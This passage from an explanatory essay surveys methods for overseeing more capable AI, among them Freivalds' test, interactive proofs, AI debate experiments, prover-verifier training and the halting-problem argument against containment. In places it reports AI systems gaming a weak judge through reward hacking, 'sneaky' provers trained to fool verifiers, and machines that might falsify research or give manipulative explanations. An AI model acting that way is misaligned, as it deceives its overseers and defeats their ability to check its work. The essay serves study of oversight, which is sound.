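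The method is new, and much of the evidence comes from the company that makes the models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful but limited confirmation.

The 10 per cent figure measures variation in numbers, not a share of the model's concepts or reasoning, so it does not show that nine-tenths of the model's thinking is alien. The 93 per cent outside the J-space belongs to representations of concepts that people can name, and some of the tasks the model can do without the J-space are ordinary, such as continuing a passage in the right language.

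The J-lens is also poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack, because it looks for directions that lead to existing words. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, though the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. A machine concept with no human name might show up as an odd mixture of words or not show up at all. To find one, researchers would have to identify a direction the model relies on and then show that no reasonable combination of human concepts could replace it.

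## Checking an answer without understanding how it was found

People who cannot find or name a machine's concepts may still be able to test its answers. Verification means establishing that an answer is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. A proof assistant does this for formal proofs, but most of the answers people want from machines don't come with a formal proof. How well people can verify those answers depends largely on whether they are easier to check than to find.

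### Why checking can cost less than finding

Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication.

The difference is far greater for large numbers. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers use as a challenge, is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. If a machine found them, a person could check the answer by multiplying them by hand, which would take fewer than 100,000 single-digit multiplications, or about 27 hours at one a second. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the primes, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this.

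Multiplying the factors together does not show a person how the machine found them. The machine may have found them by a long search, by luck, or with a concept no human could grasp, and the check works equally well in each case.

Some answers are harder to check. If a machine selects a chess move as the best one available, the obvious check is to work through every reply and every reply to those, which is as hard as finding the move. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The unsolved P versus NP problem is essentially whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

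### Freivalds' test

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that uses randomness to check the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, without repeating the multiplication. Each entry in the product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, combines a row of A with a column of B and takes 1,000 multiplications. The product has a million entries, so the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Faster methods exist, but for large matrices even the fastest known ones take more work than the test.

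Suppose a machine supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product AB.

1. The checker writes down a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by *r*, which takes a million multiplications and gives a new list of 1,000 numbers.
3. She multiplies A by this new list, which takes another million.
4. She multiplies C by *r*, which takes a third million.
5. If the results of steps 3 and 4 differ, C is wrong. If they agree, C passes.

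A correct C always passes, because multiplying *r* by B and then by A gives the same result as multiplying it by AB. A wrong C fails at least half the time. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the machine gives 51 instead of 50.

If *r* is (1, 1), then B times *r* is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times *r* is (41, 94), so the checker catches the mistake. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides come to (19, 43) and C passes, because the column with the mistake is multiplied by zero. The test catches this mistake whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time.

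The same reasoning covers larger matrices with many mistakes. For any wrong entry, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position matching that entry's column. Switching that position between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so the sides must disagree for at least one list in each pair, which shows that the machine's answer is wrong.

Twenty checks, each with a new random list, take 60 million multiplications, and the probability that a wrong matrix passes all of them is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

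The checker has to know what matrix multiplication is, but not how the machine computed C. The machine also has to give C before it receives *r*. If it had *r* = (1, 0) in advance, it could fill the second column with nonsense and still pass. The checker doesn't need to be cleverer than the machine, as long as the machine can't predict her choice of *r*.

### Questioning a powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier has little computing time, but it can make random choices and ask follow-up questions, and it does not have to trust the prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover can be able to convince it of a false one except with a small probability (soundness).

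Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether he swapped them. A friend who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

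After 20 correct answers, the man has excellent evidence that his friend can make a distinction that he can't, although he still doesn't know what red looks like. He can't be sure the difference is colour, because his friend might be looking at a scratch. People could test a machine's unfamiliar concept in a similar way, and might establish that it picks out something real without learning what that thing is.

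Questioning also works for calculations that are far too long to repeat. In the sum-check protocol, the prover claims to know the total of a formula over a large number of cases. A small example is

g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y,

added up over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so the total is 10.

1. The prover claims that the total is 10. He also claims that, for any *x*, adding the two cases y = 0 and y = 1 gives 4x + 3.
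2. The verifier checks that the two claims agree. The expression gives 3 when *x* is 0 and 7 when *x* is 1, and these add up to 10.
3. She picks a random value for *x*, say 5, for which the expression gives 23, and asks the prover to justify that number.
4. He claims that g(5, y) is 13y + 5. She checks that this gives 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
5. She picks a random value for *y*, say 4, for which the new expression gives 57. She then works out g(5, 4) from the original formula, gets 57, and accepts the total.

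A prover who claimed that the total was 11 would have to replace 4x + 3 with a false expression, because the true one adds up to 10. The two expressions would describe different straight lines, which cross at most once. If the verifier picks *x* at random from a large range, the false expression will almost certainly give a wrong number, and the prover will have to tell another lie to defend it. At the end, the verifier compares the prover's last claim with the formula. With 100 variables, the sum would have more than 10³⁰ terms, but the exchange would take only 100 rounds.

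In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir built on this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that an interactive proof can settle while the verifier's time grows only as a power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class that a computer can settle using memory that grows only as a power of the length, even if it takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes every question for which a yes answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. It also includes questions that seem much harder, such as which player wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both play perfectly.

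The theorem guarantees that a verifier can check any answer in this class, however much more intelligent the prover is and whatever concepts it uses. But it doesn't guarantee that any real machine could find the answer or act as the honest prover, since either may require an impossible amount of computing. The verifier's own work may also take too long in practice, because it can grow as a high power of the question's length. The theorem applies only to precisely stated questions, and the exchange shows the verifier that the answer is right but not necessarily why.

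### Debate between two machines

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge directly. A rival machine, rather than a person, looks for the weak point in an answer.

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, in which they can defend their own answer or attack the other's.
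4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test, and use a debate about counting primes to illustrate how it could be true.

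There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 26. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are 50 or above, and she answers 15 and 11. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the second number should be 10, so he challenges it. Alice says that there are seven primes from 50 to 74 and four from 75 to 99. Bob challenges the seven, and they keep dividing the range until Alice has to claim that a single number, such as 51, is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check one number for factors. For the primes below a billion, halving the range about 30 times would be enough.

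If both players debate perfectly, a judge with no more time than the verifier in an interactive proof can settle any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, because they don't expect practical learning systems to play perfectly on every such question. In their one experiment, two programs disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed, and each revealed pixels to persuade a third program, the judge, which could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

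### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can count the primes in each half himself. The original theory of debate assumed that the honest side could carry out an exponential number of steps if it had to. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge, and that argument may be too long to be practical.

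In experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She says it has no factors between 1 and some number X, and none between X and the number itself. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. But if he could always tell which one, he could keep dividing the range until he found the factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. He has to guess, and will probably end up challenging a true statement. If an argument has a million steps and only one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error.

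Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool anyone, because Bob can explain his test. They had more trouble with physics questions, where honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument was honest or dishonest, the judge saw one debater insist that it was sound and the other insist that it had a flaw somewhere. To decide in favour of an honest argument, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step. If an argument has 30 steps, each 99 per cent likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 74 per cent.

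Their explanation of the problem applies directly to machine concepts. An expert often reaches an answer quickly by using concepts that a layperson lacks and that she trusts from long experience. If she has to argue in a layperson's terms, her argument may become so long that she can no longer find her own mistakes in it. A machine could face the same difficulty with a human judge, even if the judge could learn its concepts but has not done so.

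Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable he thinks each claim is.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
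4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. At each stage, Alice gains in proportion to the error in Bob's estimates if she has named its direction correctly, and loses if she has named the wrong one.

Alice gains very little from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can locate. Suppose that one of her ten claims is false. Bob can be sure that the whole argument fails and still give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true claim, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

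Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can compete successfully with Alice on average, using comparable computing effort, if she divides her argument into only a few claims at a time. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that is still the majority finding even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the method rejects her answer whether it is true or false, which avoids accepting a falsehood but may lose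 a correct answer. The theory is still changing. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Whether debate helps real judges

The theorems describe ideal players, so researchers have also tested debate with language models and people. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters who had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool checked whether their quotations were genuine. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the AI.

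| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the idea that an opponent makes persuasion safer. But the debaters' main advantage was a text they could quote, and showing someone a passage they haven't seen is easier than conveying a concept they lack.

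In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges. They tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, including some in which the judge could see everything, such as mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had a text that the judge didn't, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but on the other tasks it helped only a little or not at all.

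Later results suggest when debate does help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave strong models programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a program could verify. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The researchers scored how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers. In three of the five model pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

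Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The pattern makes sense, though, because an objection such as "your program fails on this input" lets a weak judge test that input without understanding the whole program.

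Debate has also helped people with false beliefs judge more accurately. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between true and false statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate and did not improve after consultancy. When groups of judges decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

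This evidence is useful because the judges were people, 507 of them across five experiments. Still, more than four in ten individual judges chose the wrong statement after a debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that rise was not statistically significant in their own test. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant either.

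Very weak judges may be more accurate when the two AI systems cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative method raised accuracy by an average of 6.3 per cent for the weakest judges and lowered it slightly for stronger ones. The comparison used one pair of consultants, so it is only weak evidence that the best form of checking depends on the judge.

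### Training machines to give checkable answers

Another approach is to train a machine to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They showed that training a language model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a large model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier.

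1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In its "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again on a mixture of both kinds, and the cycle repeats.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produced more convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". If it also applies to harder work, people may have to give up some of a machine's best answers to get answers they can check.

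In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge that set its rewards. The problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure their results but not to train with debate. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get high rewards from the judge instead of solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

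When the model also had to play a critic who attacked its solutions, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two. Accuracy then held steady, which is more important than the gain because on questions without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall.

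In early trials, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms, so the researchers limited criticisms to 150 words. They think that systems trained in this way will usually learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real mistake properly. This would matter most for an argument that uses concepts the judge doesn't have.

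### How large a gap people can bridge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable. They let language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to oversee the other, and rated them on the Elo scale. If two players' ratings in a game differ by D points, the weaker player's chance of winning is

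1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player 400 Elo points behind should win about one game in 11. But a gap in general ability does not always produce an equal gap in a particular game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained little advantage. This is encouraging for oversight.

Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one, and so on. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated that the whole chain would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games. The estimates were lower for larger gaps. A long chain needs very reliable steps because one failure breaks it. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 per cent of the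 time. The estimates come from simple games between existing models, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds of overseeing a superintelligence, but they show why a good result with a small gap may not carry over to a large one.

People would also need more than accurate judging before relying on a system trained by debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might falsify results. The argument that it is safe requires four things: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The experiments described here mainly bear on the first two.

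### A theorem and an economic policy

None of the methods in this section can check whether people have asked the right question. Freivalds' test can confirm that C is the product of A and B, but not that the engineer should have multiplied those two matrices. The same limit applies to formal proofs, where a faulty definition can make a famous conjecture trivial. In mathematics, people can at least state the question exactly and examine each definition, but many practical questions have no exact statement.

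Suppose a machine recommends that a city exempt new flats from property tax for ten years to make housing affordable.

| | A theorem | The tax exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | A statement with exact definitions | It depends on what "affordable" means, and for whom |
| What settles a disputed step? | A fixed rule | Evidence and judgement |
| When can people check the result? | Before they use it | Mostly after the policy has taken effect |
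| Does one mistake ruin the argument? | Usually | Often not |

People can check much of the recommendation in advance by recalculating the lost tax revenue, reading the studies the machine cites, and asking a lawyer whether the city can legally grant the exemption. A debate might also reveal something the council has missed, for example that owners could demolish cheap old flats to build exempt new ones. The argument for the policy may suit prover-estimator debate better than a proof does, because several independent studies can support it and the conclusion may still hold if one of them is wrong.

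But the debate will eventually come down to a forecast, such as how many owners would demolish their buildings. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The effects of a policy likewise stay hidden until the council has acted. A trial in one district would provide some evidence, but builders might move projects there from the next district, which would make the exemption look more effective than it would be across the whole city. Even ten years later, nobody can observe what rents would have been without the exemption.

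Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough or robust enough for debate to verify. They write that supervising a machine that makes such decisions would require either a restricted kind of argument in which debaters can reliably find the flaws, or good reasons to trust what the machine has learned from its data.

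## The argument that such systems cannot be overseen

The argument from incomprehensibility concerns machines whose reasons people could not follow at all. This goes further than a city council doubting a machine's housing forecast, since the council knows what flats, taxes and rents are. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a short version by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wrote that people will "not be able to sort out the effect of any conflicts" between the machines' interests and their own, because the machines' thoughts will be incomprehensible. The full argument runs as follows.

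1. To oversee a system, people must be able to predict what it will do or understand why it does it.
2. People can neither predict nor understand a mind whose concepts exceed theirs.
3. So people cannot oversee such a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether the second premise is true depends on what "exceed" means. If the machine's concepts are new but learnable, people will understand the machine once they have learned them. Oversight would be lost permanently only if people could not learn the concepts, or if the machine produced new ones faster than people could learn them.

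### Predicting the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences. He points out that a weak player can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move she can see, so her guesses are the same for both. Her belief that Kasparov is better affects only her prediction of the result.

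Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, argues that a weaker player cannot predict a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

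Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary opponent to show that you can forecast the result of a game without being able to forecast the moves. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random with those same chances. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move that you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength that you missed.

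The same is true of systems that aren't intelligent. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader named Richard wrote that every control system works this way. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

The second premise is therefore too strong, since people can predict some things about a mind that outthinks them. But such predictions are less useful to an overseer than to a chess spectator, because they depend on knowing the system's goal, which an overseer often won't know. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program, whereas people have to infer a trained neural network's goals from its behaviour. Arbital suggests that this is sometimes possible, because someone who found a well-made alien machine could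 recognise a pipe or a power cable without knowing what the machine was for. But someone who worked out that a machine collects energy couldn't tell from that alone what it would do with the energy.

Outside chess, how a system reaches a goal matters, as well as whether it does. A passenger can correctly predict that a driver will reach the airport without foreseeing that he will drive on the pavement to get there.

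People may also fail to recognise a plan even when they see it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but he wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because he lacks the physics that explains why it works. He could still learn the physics, or feel the cold air once someone switched the machine on. People may therefore be unable to judge a plan before anyone carries it out, which is a serious problem if the plan is dangerous, but the example doesn't involve any concept that people could never acquire. *Strong uncontainability* adds that no agent can be this far ahead in every domain. For example, a superintelligence has no good moves at noughts and crosses that people don't know.

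### Why no program can detect every harmful program

Vinge's principle is about prediction without a machine's help. An engineer with a copy of Deep Blue can find its move by running the copy on the same position. Overseeing a superintelligence in the same way would mean running a copy in isolation and releasing the original only if the copy did no harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no procedure of this kind can work in every case.

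The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for all programs and inputs. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

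Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm.

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always says correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out some action that harms people.
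4. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far.
5. So Harm will call HaltHarm harmful exactly when T stops.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm does not exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To determine whether the combined program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists.

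Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would have at least one harmful action available. A control system that blocked the machine when it was going to do harm and otherwise let it act would need the checker that cannot exist.

The proof does not mention concepts or understanding. HaltHarm is a simple two-line program, and the theorem would hold even if a superintelligence were overseeing a spreadsheet. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that people lose control of a machine because they cannot understand its ideas.

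The theorem rules out only a checker that is always right. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist, and that in the best case their error rate would be arbitrarily small but not zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim.

### Running only what people can prove safe

Within weeks of the paper, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about all programs at once, whereas engineers need to know about the particular program they are working with. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable, and researchers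 have proved far larger programs correct, including an operating system.

The paper's own illustration supports this reply. The 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues), compared containment with identifying busy beavers, the Turing machines that leave the most marks on the tape before they stop. No program can identify them at every size. Among five-state machines, the record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed likely to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state machine and checked the result with the proof assistant Coq, although the general problem remains undecidable.

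Designers can also require every program to come with a proof that it is safe. A gatekeeper checks the proof mechanically and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so it never has to decide a hard case. If it receives HaltHarm with the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture inside and no proof of safety, it refuses to run it. The gatekeeper will also refuse some harmless programs, but if its definition of safety is right, it will never run a harmful one. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a checker that makes no mistakes in either direction.

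CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work on, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They say that formal proofs of safety work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input, and people would want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which nobody can describe as precisely. This is a reasonable worry, and today's neural networks make it worse, since training adjusts billions of numbers without regard to whether anyone can prove things about the result. However, it is a worry about engineering. People may never build a system that is both very useful and provably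 safe, but that doesn't follow from the halting problem. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

### Explanations that are both accurate and understandable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the part of the second premise about understanding. He calls an AI unexplainable if some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of some of its decisions. A companion paper, *Unpredictability of AI*, makes a similar case about prediction, using Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result. CSER says Alfonseca and colleagues also rely on this theorem.

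His main example is a neural network that decides on mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and every weight in the network is accurate but useless. The applicant can follow one that gives only the two most important facts, but it leaves out 98 others that also counted and might have changed the decision.

The example treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. The bank can run the network again with one fact changed and tell the applicant, "With £5,000 less debt and everything else the same, we would have approved you." That sentence is completely accurate and easy to understand. It leaves out most of what the network does, but it may be all that the applicant or a regulator needs. To find out whether the network discriminates by postcode, a regulator can change the postcodes on 10,000 applications and count how many decisions change.

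Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model, and no method can shorten every string without losing information. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter ones, so at least one ten-digit string can't be given a shorter string of its own. Yampolskiy argues by analogy that some decisions have no short explanation.

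CSER's objection to the halting argument also applies here, because the counting argument shows that some strings cannot be compressed but does not identify any decision that cannot be. Incompressible strings have no pattern. A machine that predicts the world well must have found patterns in it, which is some reason to expect its decisions to be easier to explain than random digits. The reason is weak, because patterns can be far too intricate for a person to follow.

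His argument from Gödel is weaker. He matches the machine's decisions with mathematical conjectures, and its explanations with proofs. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he grants that the matching need not preserve meaning, so an unprovable conjecture might be matched with a decision to open a door, and that would not make the decision any harder to explain.

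Yampolskiy also predicts a barrier for any concept that would need an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ compares people with one another and doesn't measure how difficult ideas are. A person with notes, colleagues and years to work can understand things that no one could take in during a test. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he writes that people would fail in practice to understand some explanations, even if they could understand them given infinite time.

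Yampolskiy is more convincing about deception. Adults give small children simplified answers, or tell them that the stork brings babies, and a machine could do the same to adults. It might tailor a false explanation to each listener's weaknesses. If people got used to accepting its answers without good explanations, they would not notice when the answers became wrong or manipulative. In the method called debate, rival AIs target people with competing explanations. Yampolskiy finds it surprising that anyone would set this up, although later experiments found that debate made human judges more accurate. The danger he describes would exist even if people could learn every concept a machine used, just as a car mechanic can invent a fault that the customer is able to understand.

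Yampolskiy's argument also applies to people. He observes that they can't explain how they recognise faces, and that they often make up reasons for what they have already done. If oversight required a complete and accurate explanation, nobody could oversee another person.

### Instructing a mind with better options

Even a perfectly obedient machine might be impossible to instruct well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that people could not have imagined and that would fit human concepts badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he uses an analogy. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, and describes several ways this could go, with the humans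 bound by a different rule in each.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perform tasks that ants recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys many colonies, and the humans never study it |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside the ants in order to kill them |
| Only tell the ants things | They can say where food is but cannot explain infection |
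| Study freely, but act only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They settle other planets to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood more | A council of humans argues about what that is, and the ants cannot settle it |

Anteater farming differs from familiar stories about machines that take orders too literally, because the ants could not have foreseen the farms and no one could explain the farms to them afterwards. In the familiar stories, people can see what went wrong, as when a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips.

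Conitzer considers the reply that intelligence may not go much beyond the human level, so that people could, with effort and help, still contribute usefully to a superintelligence's decisions. He doubts this because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near a limit. He finds it more plausible that language and culture let people understand ever more, but thinks no one could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. As evidence, he says that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. But physicists can use the theory without finding it intuitive, which is more than ants can do with the idea of a fungus.

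The analogy also makes instruction look harder than it may be, because ants, unlike people, have no general concepts to use in instructions. A general instruction can cover options that its author never imagined. The 11th-century householder, who knew nothing of air conditioners, could still have asked for a cool house in which nobody got hurt.

Rules can stop fitting the circumstances they govern, as the rules about land ownership did when aeroplanes arrived. Courts and legislatures could revise those rules because they understood what an aeroplane did. If a machine created a thousand such cases a day by means nobody understood, people could not settle them one by one.

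Conitzer's examples nevertheless count against the conclusion that oversight is impossible. Ants who let humans act only in ways the ants can recognise keep a good deal of control over them, but lose the colonies that an antifungal would have saved. Conitzer acknowledges that some people might settle for such a limited arrangement, and asks only that they admit what they would give up. He doesn't consider the task hopeless, but he makes the large assumption throughout that people would have the technical means to make a machine obey.

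### Surgeons, markets and aircraft

Much of the oversight that people already carry out doesn't require prediction or understanding, contrary to the first premise. Alfonseca asked in an interview with Yuan (2021) whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but hospitals, employers and courts oversee people every day.

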